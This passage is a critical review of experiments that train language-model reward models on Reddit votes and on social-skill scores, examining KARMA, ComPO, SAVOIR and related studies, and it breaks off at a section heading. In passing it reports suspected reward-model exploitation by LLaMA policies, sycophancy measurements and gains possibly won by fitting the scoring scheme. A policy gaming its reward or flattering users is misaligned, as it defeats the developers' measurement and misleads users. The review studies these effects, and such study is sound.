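| "Enjoy the quiet" | 5 minutes | 1,200 | 120 | 10% |
| "Dibs on his parking space" | 40 minutes | 300 | 60 | 20% |
| "Change the locks" | 3 hours | 200 | 80 | 40% |

"Enjoy the quiet" has the highest raw score of the three, although readers who saw all three would probably like it least. The later-comment-wins rule drops both pairs that include it and keeps only "Change the locks" over "Dibs on his parking space", which is correct. The one-hour window keeps only "Enjoy the quiet" over "Dibs on his parking space", which is wrong, because "Enjoy the quiet" was posted 35 minutes earlier and so had many more readers.

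The Stanford rule discards misleading pairs without correcting them, so the reward model never learns that the parking joke is better than "Enjoy the quiet". The rule also means that the first comment in a thread can only appear as the rejected reply. If quick one-liners tend to come first and careful answers later, a reward model could learn to score one-liners lower just because they were posted early.

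The rule also doesn't prevent herding. If two equally good comments would each have finished on 40 points, a stray early upvote could raise the later one to 50, an increase of the size that Muchnik and colleagues found. The dataset would then record a preference for the later comment. Stanford's documentation acknowledges that the labels might have been different if people had voted independently. It also suggests training on pairs with a large score ratio, such as two to one, which would exclude this example.

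Models trained on the Stanford data reach 72% to 73% accuracy overall, and 65% to 80% on individual subreddits, but do poorly on subreddits unrelated to their training data. They mostly learn about helpfulness, because Stanford chose subreddits such as askculinary and legaladvice, where people value useful answers with some objective basis, and left out those entirely about personal experience. This selection makes the labels cleaner but less informative about tact.

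Another correction divides a comment's score by its parent's. KARMA, for instance, labels a comment as rewarding if it reaches 40% of the parent's score, to adjust for community size. Compare that with a fixed threshold of 100 points, again with invented scores:

| Case | Parent | Reply | At least 100 points? | Reply ÷ parent | At least 40%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small subreddit | 50 | 30 | No | 60% | Yes |
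| Large subreddit | 2,000 | 300 | Yes | 15% | No |
| Barely noticed exchange | 2 | 1 | No | 50% | Yes |

The ratio changes all three labels. The first two changes are reasonable, because a score of 300 means less when the parent got 2,000. The third is an accident of Reddit starting every comment with one point, which makes a reply that nobody voted on count as a success if its parent has only two. The ratio doesn't correct for timing, so a reply posted a day late is still at a disadvantage because it has fewer readers than its parent had. It also creates a new shortcut, because a very popular parent makes the threshold hard to reach, and a model can then predict failure from the parent's text without judging the reply.

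### Whether the parent comment improves prediction

A more recent study comes close to comparing response-only and conversation-conditioned models on votes. Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *VASTU*, collected 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits, written in 2016 and 2017. Half scored in the top 5% of their community, and the rest below its 70th percentile. Models had to tell the two groups apart with different amounts of context. The figures are AUCs:

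| Model | Comment | Comment and community | Comment, community and parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 3 4B, fine-tuned | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

For the fine-tuned model, the parent comment added 0.05 and the community's name and description added 0.01. Prompted models gained less from the parent comment, so training on votes seems to teach a model how to use that comment.

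But these AUCs pool comments from different threads and posting times. A parent comment can indicate that a thread is likely to be busy, which helps predict a reply's score without showing whether the reply fits. In the earlier notation, some of the 0.05 may belong to a(x), the part that can't help a policy choose between replies. Measuring within-prompt accuracy with and without the parent would separate that part from the effect of fit.

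Better training also made up for missing context. ModernBERT, a small text encoder, scored 0.73 without seeing the parent when trained on all 15 communities together, and 0.74 when trained on each community separately. DialogRPT, trained on votes across Reddit, scored 0.59.

### What readers approve of

Even if all replies were seen equally often, an upvote could mean several things. Gao and colleagues suggest that people may upvote to express agreement or appreciation instead of writing a reply. In Zayats and Ostendorf's data, the comment "Republicans are fundamentally dishonest" ended at the lowest score level, and it is hard to tell whether voters objected to the claim or its wording. None of these studies separates voters' agreement with a reply from their judgment of its quality.

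Style does matter to voters. *The Language of Approval* (Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan, 2025) analysed 11 million Reddit posts, controlling for the author's record, timing and community. Posts that were one standard deviation more readable had about 40% higher odds of a high score, while toxicity lowered the odds by only about 5%. These estimates assume that no unmeasured factor affects both wording and votes, and posts may differ from replies. Votes are weak evidence of civility in VASTU too, where ranking comments by how non-toxic they were gave an AUC of 0.45, slightly worse than chance.

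Votes contain some information about humour and familiarity. Prompted language models in VASTU rejected more than 80% of the comments that communities valued, often missing inside references, casual jokes and personal experience. A reward model could learn from votes that such replies are welcome in the right context, which it would not learn from a generic standard of helpfulness.

However, most voters are bystanders, and the person being replied to has only one vote. If someone posts that their manager has died, strangers may upvote a clever joke that the poster finds cruel. When Gao and colleagues asked people which of two machine-written replies they would rather send or receive, the combination of their rankers that best fit the answers gave predicted votes a weight of 1.0 and the predicted number of direct replies a weight of −0.5. Replies that attract many responses on a forum can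 be less appealing in a private exchange.

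## The KARMA experiment on Reddit conversations

For KARMA, Scott and Roberts trained two reward models on Reddit votes. One took the conversation as input, and the other also took the community's name and the time of posting. The second predicted votes better, but a 1-billion-parameter Falcon model trained on its scores did worse on a humour test and produced more toxic text. If that result holds, extra context can improve a reward model's offline accuracy and still make the chat model worse.

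### Data, reward model and training

The data comes from Pushshift, a public archive of Reddit. Scott and Roberts removed explicit, non-text and non-English material and kept only posts with several substantive replies. That left about 80,000 posts and 400,000 comments from 14,000 communities, an average of 29 comments per community. That may be enough for a model to learn how often replies in a community succeed, but it is little evidence of what the community finds funny.

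Each example contains a post, the parent comment, some sibling comments (other replies in the same exchange) and the reply itself. In one, the poster asks why people are so uncurious when they carry the library of Alexandria in their pockets. The parent commenter jokes that AI is now curious on our behalf, and another commenter blames easier dopamine hits in a sibling comment. The reply is "AI didn't kill curiosity, it just made distraction way easier than learning", and its label is "rewarding". Scott and Roberts describe this reward model as relying exclusively on conversational context, which means that it gets no metadata, but its input does include the reply.

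Scott and Roberts fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA-1B on about 360,000 examples to predict the probability that a reply's score is at least 40% of its parent's. They used this probability directly as the reward in PPO.

Under this choice, the rewards of two replies can differ by at most 1. The KL coefficient β was 0.5, so by the formula for the optimal policy, training can raise the odds of one reply against another by a factor of at most e^(1/0.5), or about 7.4.

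The other consequence is that the situation part of the score no longer cancels out. Suppose the reward model's raw score, before conversion to a probability, is a point higher for the joke about Tom's parking space than for the condolence:

| Conversation | Raw scores | Probabilities | Change in the joke's odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| About half of replies succeed | 1 and 0 | 0.73 and 0.50 | × 1.59 |
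| Nearly all replies succeed | 4 and 3 | 0.98 and 0.95 | × 1.06 |

The joke has the same lead in both rows, but the policy learns much less from it in the second. Anything that changes how the reward model interprets the situation, including metadata, can change how strongly it prefers one reply to another.

In each PPO step, the policy received a conversation in the reward model's format and wrote a reply, which the reward model scored. Scott and Roberts trained six policies this way, each on about 100,000 examples: Falcon with 1 and 7 billion parameters, LLaMA with 8 billion, and Pythia with 70 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion. They left out LLaMA-1B because they expected it to exploit a reward model made from the same network.

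The KARMA experiment trained each policy in two versions. The Benign version used prompts from UltraChat-200k, a curated set of chat dialogues, so its training included no Reddit text. The Toxic version used the Reddit conversations. The experiment compared both with the base model, which had neither kind of training. No policy was trained on the same prompts with a different reward, so a change from the base model could come from PPO in general and have little to do with votes.

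### Adding the community and the time of posting

Adding the subreddit's name and the date and time of posting as inputs raised the reward model's AUC from 0.7497 to 0.772 and its F1 from 0.7166 to 0.7521. The held-out set has about 40,000 comments, so sampling error can't explain gains of this size. But both metrics pool comments from different conversations, so the gain may come largely from learning which subreddits and posting times attract more votes.

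Scott and Roberts then trained two of the policies on the metadata-conditioned reward model. Their full results:

| Policy and measure | Base | Conversation | Conversation and metadata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-1B, humour (higher is better) | 0.498 | 0.514 | 0.491 |
| Falcon-1B, stereotype score | −0.133 | −0.239 | −0.226 |
| Falcon-1B, toxicity (lower is better) | 0.058 | 0.041 | 0.100 |
| Falcon-1B, sycophancy (lower is better) | 0.482 | 0.383 | 0.593 |
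| Pythia-1B, humour (higher is better) | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.499 |
| Pythia-1B, stereotype score | −0.200 | −0.431 | −0.300 |
| Pythia-1B, toxicity (lower is better) | 0.071 | 0.053 | −0.018 |
| Pythia-1B, sycophancy (lower is better) | −0.002 | −0.012 | −0.015 |

Falcon-1B trained with metadata is worse than the base model on humour, toxicity and sycophancy (a tendency to agree with the user whatever the facts), while Falcon-1B trained on the conversation alone is better than the base model on all three. The version trained with metadata is more than twice as toxic as the one trained without it.

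This doesn't hold for Pythia-1B. Its humour scores barely differ, and the metadata version scores better on toxicity and sycophancy, though the sycophancy gap is only 0.003. Its toxicity score of −0.018 is odd because the other toxicity scores in the paper are all positive, as expected for an average rating. The minus sign may be a mistake, in which case 0.018 is the lowest of the three scores. Or the cell may mistakenly show the change from the base model's 0.071, which would make the actual score 0.053, the same as the version trained on the conversation alone. Under either explanation, metadata didn't make Pythia-1B more toxic.

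So the evidence that metadata is harmful comes almost entirely from one small policy. Scott and Roberts report no repeated runs, and reinforcement learning can give noticeably different results when only the random seed changes. They mention greater variance in the metadata arm but don't say how much greater.

KARMA also doesn't show whether seeing the conversation helped, because both reward models saw the post, the parent comment, the sibling comments and the reply, and none saw the reply alone. An arm with a reply-only reward model would also have supplied the missing control for the effects of PPO itself. Scott and Roberts tested metadata only with 1-billion-parameter policies, and they report no sentiment, TruthfulQA or MMLU scores for the metadata arm.

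Scott and Roberts describe the same approach in the abstract of another paper, *Reward-Guided Fine-Tuning of Language Models with Social Feedback* (2026), published in the proceedings of the FLAIRS conference. There they claim improved humour and engagement, comparable reasoning ability, and shifts in toxicity and bias. But in the KARMA paper, they write that this earlier work has a similar intent and contains no execution or empirical evaluation. The two descriptions contradict each other, and the conference abstract should not be counted as a replication or as independent support.

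### Humour without a conversation

Scott and Roberts chose humour and sentiment as their two pragmatic tasks. These are the scores of all six policies:

| Policy | Humour: base | Benign | Toxic | Sentiment: base | Benign | Toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-1B | 0.498 | 0.514 | 0.527 | 0.584 | 0.620 | 0.608 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.535 | 0.629 | 0.634 | 0.626 |
| LLaMA-8B | 0.509 | 0.512 | 0.516 | 0.532 | 0.526 | 0.526 |
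| Pythia-70M | 0.489 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.298 | 0.306 | 0.292 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.501 | 0.376 | 0.429 | 0.373 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.499 | 0.510 | 0.515 | 0.368 | 0.384 | 0.368 |

Every humour score rises after training, and five of the six sentiment scores rise in the Benign version. The rises are mostly small, and the humour scores are all close to 0.5.

The humour benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a short text is a joke, although Scott and Roberts present it as a test of recognising and generating suitable humour in conversation. In *ColBERT*, Annamoradnejad and Zoghi (2020) built the dataset from 100,000 short jokes and 100,000 Huffington Post headlines. They kept texts of 10 to 18 words and changed the headlines to ordinary capitalisation, so that a model couldn't identify the jokes by length or capitals. The dataset contains no conversations, so the labels don't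 depend on what was said before. Even if "Dibs on his parking space" were long enough to include, it would get the same label whether Tom was in Bali or dead.

Since half the texts are jokes, guessing scores 0.5. Annamoradnejad and Zoghi set aside 40,000 texts for testing. Taking the scores as accuracies on those texts, the standard error of a score near 0.5 is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 40,000) = 0.0025

and that of the difference between two models is about 0.0035, if their errors are independent. In the Benign version, the two Falcon models gain 0.016, or about 4.5 standard errors. Pythia-70M and Pythia-6.9B gain 0.011, about three standard errors. The gains of LLaMA-8B and Pythia-1B are within one. The gap of 0.023 between Falcon-1B's two reward models is about 6.5 standard errors, so it isn't an accident of which texts were in the test. It could still be an accident of the training run, which this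 calculation doesn't cover.

Scott and Roberts report that the humour gains are significant at p < 0.01 across all models. That figure can't come from the six pairs of scores, because even if all six improved, a paired test would give a one-sided p-value of 1/64, or 0.016. It presumably comes from the 40,000 individual texts. A very small gain can be significant in a sample that large, though Pythia-1B's gain of 0.001 is only 40 more correct answers.

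Statistical significance aside, these policies are poor at the task. Falcon-7B's best score, 0.535, amounts to 1,400 more correct answers than guessing would give. Pythia-70M goes from slightly worse than guessing to exactly as good as guessing, which would also happen if it had started giving every text the same label. Annamoradnejad and Zoghi's simple classifiers, which use little more than word counts, got 72% to 88% right, and their own neural network got 98.2%. Those systems had trained on 160,000 labelled examples and the KARMA policies on none, so the comparison is weak evidence of the policies' ability. It does show that jokes and headlines use quite different vocabulary, and that a model can separate them without understanding the jokes.

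Another problem is that the jokes come from Reddit, mostly r/jokes and r/cleanjokes, while the serious texts come from a news site. A policy could therefore improve on this test by becoming more familiar with how Redditors write, without getting better at humour. The Toxic versions, which trained on Reddit conversations, gained at least as much as the Benign ones on every policy. This is consistent with that explanation, but also with policies learning humour from Reddit.

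### Sentiment in texts of unknown origin

The sentiment test is to classify a short text as positive, neutral or negative. The dataset has 41,643 texts with a median length of 13 words, according to Bonilla's *Sentiment Analysis Datasets*, a guide from a data-analytics company. He notes that the dataset's documentation names no author, source or paper, so nobody can tell what kind of text it contains. Neutral is the most common label, at 37%.

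A policy that always answered "neutral" would therefore score about 0.37. The base versions of Pythia-1B and Pythia-6.9B score at that level, and every version of Pythia-70M scores well below it. For these models, a higher score might come from a change in which label they favour.

The test file in Sp1786, *multiclass-sentiment-analysis-dataset*, is about 12% of the total size, which suggests that it holds about 5,100 texts. The standard error of a difference between two models would then be roughly 0.01. The Benign gains of Falcon-1B (0.036) and Pythia-1B (0.053) are well beyond sampling error by that standard. Pythia-6.9B's gain of 0.016 is doubtful, and the other three changes are too small to interpret. Only Falcon-1B clearly improves in the Toxic version.

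Scott and Roberts count sentiment as pragmatic because it depends on explicit and implicit social cues. It sometimes does, as when a remark is sarcastic, but the policy labels each text without seeing earlier messages or choosing a reply. Neither test measures whether a policy writes more fitting replies after training, which is the purpose of a better reward model.

### Stereotypes, toxicity and sycophancy

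Scott and Roberts also tested for side effects. The three figures in each cell are for the base model, the Benign version and the Toxic version:

| Policy | Stereotype score | Toxicity | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-1B | −0.133 / −0.239 / −0.203 | 0.058 / 0.041 / 0.070 | 0.482 / 0.383 / 0.182 |
| Falcon-7B | −0.123 / −0.268 / −0.221 | 0.068 / 0.038 / 0.078 | 0.470 / 0.355 / 0.210 |
| LLaMA-8B | 0.023 / −0.026 / −0.101 | 0.069 / 0.070 / 0.093 | 0.998 / 1.011 / 1.103 |
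| Pythia-70M | −0.192 / −2.070 / −0.321 | 0.095 / 0.061 / 0.028 | 0.001 / −0.011 / 0.003 |
| Pythia-1B | −0.200 / −0.431 / −0.321 | 0.071 / 0.053 / 0.037 | −0.002 / −0.012 / 0.003 |
| Pythia-6.9B | −0.207 / −0.240 / −0.205 | 0.078 / 0.039 / 0.057 | −0.003 / −0.010 / 0.002 |

The stereotype score comes from *CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020), a set of 1,508 sentence pairs collected from American crowdworkers. The two sentences in a pair are nearly identical, but one is about a historically disadvantaged group and the other about an advantaged one. For example, one sentence says that people who live in trailer parks are alcoholics, and its pair says the same about people who live in mansions. The test records which sentence in each pair a language model assigns a higher probability.

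Scott and Roberts treat lower scores as better and conclude that KARMA reduces bias, except on race in the Benign version. Race is the largest category, with about a third of the pairs. But a model with no stereotypes shouldn't prefer either sentence in a pair. Nangia and colleagues say the ideal model would prefer the stereotypical sentence in 50% of pairs, and they expect an unbiased model's confidence to cluster around zero. Scott and Roberts' score appears to be the average difference in log-probability between the two sentences. If so, the ideal score is zero, and a negative score means the model prefers the anti-stereotypical sentence on average.

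Five of the six base models start below zero, and Benign training moves all five further from zero. The sixth, LLaMA-8B, goes from 0.023 to −0.026, so it ends about as far from zero as it began. Pythia-70M's score drops to −2.070, more than ten times its starting value, which looks more like damage to the model than fairness. Treating zero as the target also reverses two results in the metadata comparison, because the metadata versions of Falcon-1B and Pythia-1B are then less biased than the versions trained on the conversation alone.

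Zero isn't a reliable target for these models either, because some groups' names are more common in text than others', and a common name makes its whole sentence more probable. Nangia and colleagues corrected for this by taking the differing words as given and measuring only the probability of the shared words. They designed that method for masked language models, which fill in gaps using the words on both sides, and knew of no tractable way to apply it reliably to ordinary language models, which read from left to right. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey, accepts log-probability scoring for such models but notes that they may need adaptations.

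The quality of the pairs is also in doubt. *In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures* (2023) cites a review by Blodgett and colleagues that found only 3% of the samples admissible. These scores are therefore weak evidence for any claim about bias, including that KARMA increases it.

The toxicity results are easier to interpret because toxicity is measured on text that the policies write. Benign training lowers toxicity in five of the six policies and leaves LLaMA-8B about where it was. Toxic training raises it in three and lowers it in the other three. A reward model trained on Reddit votes evidently doesn't always make a policy more toxic, at least when the prompts are ordinary chat.

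Scott and Roberts don't explain the scale of the sycophancy scores, which run from slightly below zero to above 1 and so can't be percentages. The Falcon models become less sycophantic in both versions, and the drop is larger in the Toxic version. The Pythia models' scores stay within about 0.01 of their starting values. Scott and Roberts found no significant overall effect of Benign training.

LLaMA-8B is the exception on sentiment, toxicity and sycophancy. Scott and Roberts suspect that it could exploit the reward model more easily because both belong to the LLaMA family. They don't test this, and the experiment has only one LLaMA policy, so the exception could equally be a peculiarity of that model.

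### Losses on factual tests

Scott and Roberts measured factual accuracy with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Higher is better on both:

| Policy | TruthfulQA: base | Benign | Toxic | MMLU: base | Benign | Toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-1B | −23.265 | −34.629 | −31.118 | 0.393 | 0.391 | 0.369 |
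| Falcon-7B | −21.577 | −35.120 | −38.410 | 0.653 | 0.643 | 0.623 |
| LLaMA-8B | −22.990 | −36.186 | −30.984 | 0.541 | 0.537 | 0.532 |
| Pythia-70M | −17.478 | −19.440 | −5.435 | 0.198 | 0.192 | 0.195 |
| Pythia-1B | −23.199 | −37.390 | −5.436 | 0.233 | 0.229 | 0.229 |
| Pythia-6.9B | −26.817 | −34.880 | −20.950 | 0.248 | 0.241 | 0.243 |

Benign training lowers the TruthfulQA score of all six policies and lowers MMLU by 0.002 to 0.010. Toxic training raises the TruthfulQA scores of the three Pythia models, contrary to the claim in the KARMA paper's abstract that factuality falls in all conditions. Two of those scores are hard to believe, because Pythia-70M and Pythia-1B differ in size by a factor of 14 but score within 0.001 of each other, and their stereotype scores are identical. Both policies may have collapsed into similar output, or there may be a copying error.

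Scott and Roberts conclude that votes reward misconceptions. They considered whether PPO had instead made the policies forget what they knew, but rejected this because MMLU scores hardly fell. That argument doesn't work for the Pythia models, because they were already scoring at or below 0.25, the score expected from guessing on a four-option test, so MMLU couldn't show whether they had lost knowledge.

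The size of the TruthfulQA losses suggests another explanation, that the policies drifted much further than the reward warranted. Scott and Roberts don't define the scale, but the values look like log-probabilities of reference answers. If so, Falcon-1B's fall of 11.4 means that the answers became about 86,000 times less probable. With a reward between 0 and 1 and β at 0.5, the optimal policy can't change any reply's log-probability by more than 2. This limit applies to the training prompts, which don't include TruthfulQA's questions, but five of the six losses are four to seven times as large.

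This kind of drift doesn't necessarily make a policy less truthful. If the policy now writes in a different style, both the true and the false reference answers become less probable. Comparing their probabilities would show whether the policy had shifted toward misconceptions. Until someone compares them, it is plausible but unproven that Reddit's votes make the policy less truthful.

### Shortcut or missing metadata

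Scott and Roberts attribute the metadata result to shortcut learning. In their account, the subreddit and the time of posting predict votes well on Reddit but contain no pragmatic information that applies elsewhere. A reward model with access to them can predict votes without learning much about tone or fit, in which case a policy trained on its rewards would learn little.

This account is plausible for the time of posting, which mainly affects how many people see a reply. It is less convincing for the subreddit, because a community's norms are part of what makes a joke acceptable. If the metadata-conditioned model did learn from metadata at the expense of learning about replies, it should be worse at ranking replies within a single thread, where the subreddit is the same for all of them. Scott and Roberts didn't check this, and the model's higher pooled AUC doesn't show whether it's true.

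A simpler possibility is that the reward model was scoring unfamiliar input. Chat prompts have no subreddit and no time of posting on Reddit. If the metadata arm trained on UltraChat, as the comparison with the Benign scores suggests, those fields must have been blank or filled with invented values, but Scott and Roberts don't say what they contained. The reward model had been trained only with real values, so its scores could be unreliable even if it had learned a great deal about tone.

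Missing metadata can do this kind of damage in pre-trained language models. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 1.6 billion parameters on web documents. A model that saw every document with its web address averaged 50.3 on ten tasks when tested without addresses, against 55.7 for a model trained without any. Leaving the address off 10% of the documents removed the loss, with an average of 56.4 when those documents were mixed in throughout training and 56.7 when they all came at the end.

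The contents of the field can also matter. The model trained with plain documents at the end scored 60.9 on a test of common-sense questions when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6 when it began with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. By analogy, a reward model given the name of a rough subreddit might reward rough replies to polite chat prompts. This could have contributed to Falcon-1B's rise in toxicity, although the KARMA paper doesn't show that it did.

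The harm isn't inevitable. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) used artificial languages and found that models trained with metadata predicted text better than models trained without it when metadata was available at test time, and about as well when it wasn't. Both studies tested language models that predict text, and a reward model may react differently to an empty field.

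A run on Reddit prompts would distinguish between the two explanations. Each reward model would train the same starting policy on the same Reddit conversations, with the true subreddit and time of posting included in the metadata arm. If the metadata policy still did worse, missing fields couldn't be the reason, which would support the shortcut explanation. If the gap disappeared, the empty fields probably caused the original result. The experiment would need several seeds per arm because Falcon-1B and Pythia-1B behaved so differently.

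Hiding the metadata in some of the reward model's training examples, as Gao and Wettig's team did with web addresses, would be a less decisive test because we would expect an improvement under either explanation. The reward model would be trained on empty fields, but it would also have to learn from the conversation whenever the metadata was missing. A check that needs less compute, because it involves no policy training, is to score a fixed set of chat replies with the fields blank, then with various subreddits and dates, and count how often the ranking of the replies changes.

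## Other training experiments with social or contextual rewards

In KARMA, giving the reward model the subreddit's name and the time of posting made one of two policies worse. *COMPO* (Kumar, Park and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite result with the subreddit's name alone. The main difference is that COMPO's policy also received the name, and its judge compared replies by that community's taste.

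### Writing for a particular community

The ComPO experiment (October 2024) trained Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, on 1.37 million pairs of Reddit comments from 187 subreddits in five subject areas. The communities in each area discuss similar questions but often reward different answers. For example, r/AskHistorians expects detailed answers with sources, while r/History has no such rule. The pairs follow the Stanford dataset's later-comment rule, and the preferred comment in each pair has at least twice the other's score.

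Kumar and colleagues first trained two reward models, one with the subreddit's name in its input and one without, and measured their accuracy on held-out pairs. They then trained policies with DPO, again with and without the name, and had GPT-4 choose which of two replies would get more upvotes in the subreddit where the question came from. In ComPO, the version with the name, the name precedes the question during supervised fine-tuning, during DPO, and when the finished policy writes its replies. The last column compares ComPO given a random subreddit's name with ComPO given the right one. All figures are percentages:

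| Subject | Reward accuracy without name | Reward accuracy with name | ComPO's win rate over DPO without name | Win rate of random name over right name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 66.1 | 66.2 | 55.6 | 44.2 |
| Finance | 65.7 | 66.0 | 56.7 | 47.8 |
| Politics | 63.4 | 64.2 | 59.7 | 41.2 |
| History | 64.1 | 65.2 | 62.3 | 43.8 |
| Gender and sexuality | 63.3 | 64.5 | 55.0 | 46.1 |

These are within-prompt accuracies, so the name can't raise them just by indicating which communities vote more, as it may have done in KARMA. But the gains are tiny. The gain for gender and sexuality, measured on 18,412 test pairs, is a little over two standard errors if the two models' errors are independent. The gain for history is nearly as large, but it was measured on 714 pairs and is less than half a standard error.

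Adding the community's name raised accuracy by about one point, yet it gave the policy a win rate of 62%. A likely reason for the difference is that people wrote both comments in a pair for the same community, so both usually suit it and the name doesn't help much in choosing between them. A policy could write for any community, so the name narrows its options much more. When someone on r/Conservative asked for reliable news sources, the policy without the name recommended CNN, the *New York Times* and the *Guardian*, among others. ComPO suggested *Reason*, *National Review*, Bloomberg and Fox News, and the human raters all preferred its answer.

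The random names show that the policy uses the name and that a wrong one is harmful. But neither test shows whether the reward needs the name. ComPO and the DPO baseline receive different inputs at every stage, including when generating text. DPO also has no separate reward model, so the policy and the reward always have the same context. Isolating the effect of the reward's context would require training two reward models, one with the name and one without, and using each to train a policy that always receives the name.

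Some evidence suggests that the preference training matters. With supervised fine-tuning alone, the version with the community name won only 49.6% to 55.2% of comparisons against the version without it. So showing the policy which community liked which comment wasn't enough in most subjects, and the benefit appeared mainly after DPO.

The win rates for ComPO are also hard to reconcile with one another. ComPO and the DPO baseline had win rates within 0.6 points of each other in all five subjects when each competed against a policy that had only supervised fine-tuning with the name. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, two policies with the same record against a common opponent should be about even, but ComPO beat the baseline in 55% to 62% of comparisons. GPT-4's choices evidently don't fit a single scale of quality, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

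Human raters preferred ComPO's reply in 46.5% of judgments and the baseline's in 37.1%, and called the rest ties. Three raters judged each of 239 questions from eight subreddits. ComPO's lead is 1.6 standard errors from an even split if the three judgments of a question count as one piece of evidence, and 2.7 if they count as independent. Agreement between raters was modest, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.36 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The raters were guessing at other people's votes, and only 58% of them used the subreddit in question at least occasionally. ComPO did best on r/Conservative, where it led by 50.6% to 27.6%. Results for history were mixed, although GPT-4 had found the largest benefit there.

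Both policies are also weak, with 14.2% of ComPO's replies and 18.8% of the baseline's marked as gibberish or repetitive by at least one rater. Part of ComPO's lead may therefore come from producing fewer such replies.

The benefit was smaller when the question already revealed the community. A question about Australian pensions, for instance, probably comes from r/AusFinance, so naming the subreddit would add little. Kumar and colleagues trained a classifier to guess the subreddit from the question. ComPO was less likely to win when the classifier gave the right subreddit a high probability (p = 0.004). The effect is small, since their coefficient of −0.0234 implies that if this probability fell from 90% to 1%, ComPO's chance of winning would rise from, say, 55.0% to 57.6%.

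### Rewards for social quality as well as the goal

Upvotes combine many kinds of approval into one number, but SOTOPIA, a test environment for social skills, scores some of them separately. Two language-model agents, each with a private goal, act out a scene such as haggling over second-hand furniture. A language model then scores each agent on seven dimensions. The main one is how well the agent achieved its goal, scored from 0 to 10, and others include the state of the relationship and respect for social norms. Comparing a reward based on the goal alone with one that includes some of the other dimensions would show whether rewarding social quality improves behaviour.

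*Sotopia-RL* (2025) supplements the goal reward with auxiliary rewards for relationship and knowledge-seeking, which support the goal. A language model reads the finished conversation and estimates how much each utterance contributed to the outcome. Each utterance's reward is its share of the score, combined across these dimensions. *Sotopia-RL* presents both scoring single utterances and using several dimensions as critical to stable and effective training.

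*SAVOIR* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of combined score, weighted 50% for the goal, 30% for the relationship and 20% for knowledge, but divides it among utterances differently. It values an utterance by its effect on the later conversation. To estimate this, it keeps some of the agent's utterances and the partner's answers to them, deletes the rest, has language models continue the conversation from there twice, and averages the scores. It then divides the credit by Shapley values, a method from game theory that calculates how much each utterance adds to the score when it is put back, averaged over every order in which the utterances could be restored.

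Suppose an agent wants a colleague to cover Tom's work on Monday, and says two things: an apology for the short notice and an offer to return the favour. With invented scores:

| Utterances kept | Average score of the continuations |
|---|---|
| Neither | 5 |
| Apology | 6 |
| Offer | 7 |
| Both | 9 |

The apology adds 1 point on its own and 2 points when the offer is already there, so its credit is the average, 1.5. The offer adds 2 points on its own and 3 after the apology, so its credit is 2.5. The two credits add up to the 4-point difference between the first and last rows. The apology's credit is higher than the 1 point it adds alone because it also makes the offer more persuasive.

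The number of combinations doubles with each utterance, so Feng and colleagues sample at most 200 per conversation. They then train a reward model to predict an utterance's credit from the scene, the goals, the conversation so far and the utterance itself. They train the policy, built on Qwen2.5 7B, first on GPT-4o's conversations and then with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples several outputs for one prompt and makes those with above-average reward for the group more likely.

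The results below are for 14 difficult scenes with GPT-4o as the partner. The first four rows test the two changes, and the last three keep both but alter the weights:

| Reward | Weights: goal / relationship / knowledge | Goal score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sotopia-RL, rerun | Not varied | 6.68 | 3.29 |
| Simulated continuations only | 50 / 30 / 20 | 6.89 | 3.38 |
| Shapley values only | 50 / 30 / 20 | 6.96 | 3.42 |
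| SAVOIR, with both | 50 / 30 / 20 | 7.18 | 3.51 |
| More weight on the goal | 70 / 20 / 10 | 7.12 | 3.38 |
| More weight on the relationship | 40 / 40 / 20 | 7.05 | 3.49 |
| Equal weights | 33 / 33 / 33 | 6.98 | 3.46 |

The first four rows are about credit assignment. Every reward model in them sees the conversation and counts social quality, so neither feature can explain the improvement from 6.68 to 7.18. The rows with different weights are more relevant, but none rewards the goal alone. Even the one that weights the goal most gives 30% to the other two dimensions.

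Lowering the goal's weight from 70% to 50% raised the average score by 0.13 and didn't reduce the goal score. This suggests that rewarding social quality does little harm to goal performance, but differences this small mean little with 14 scenes. Feng and colleagues attribute the differences to a positive correlation between the three dimensions, since conversations that reach the goal also tend to go well in other respects. If that's right, a policy trained on the goal alone might behave much the same, which makes the missing comparison more important.

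SAVOIR's headline gain of 7.5% is over Feng and colleagues' rerun of Sotopia-RL, though they describe it as a gain over the strongest baseline. GPT-4o scored higher than that rerun, at 6.97, so SAVOIR's lead over the best competitor is 3%. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet replaced GPT-4o as the partner, SAVOIR beat Sotopia-RL by only 6.64 to 6.54. The training reward also uses the same scoring scheme as the test, so some of the gain may come from learning what scores well under that scheme.

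Five human raters also scored SAVOIR's replies higher than Sotopia-RL's for how strategic they were, at 4.06 against 3.41 out of 5. The instructions described the top score in terms of tactics such as anchoring and timing. Being strategic is a different skill from tact, so a hard bargainer could score well and still be unpleasant to deal with.

In one published example that depends on tact, Sophia has back pain and wants to sleep in a separate bed without hurting her partner Eli's feelings. Eli offers to find a mattress topper and extra pillows. Sophia thanks him warmly, then asks for separate beds. According to Feng and colleagues, other reward models score her reply highly because it is polite, while SAVOIR's reward model gives it a neutral score because the request could feel like a rejection straight after his offers. A response-only reward model would be given the thanks and the request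 but not Eli's offers. However, this is a single example that the researchers chose, and the neutral score is right only if one agrees with their reading of the scene.

### One rating for a whole conversation

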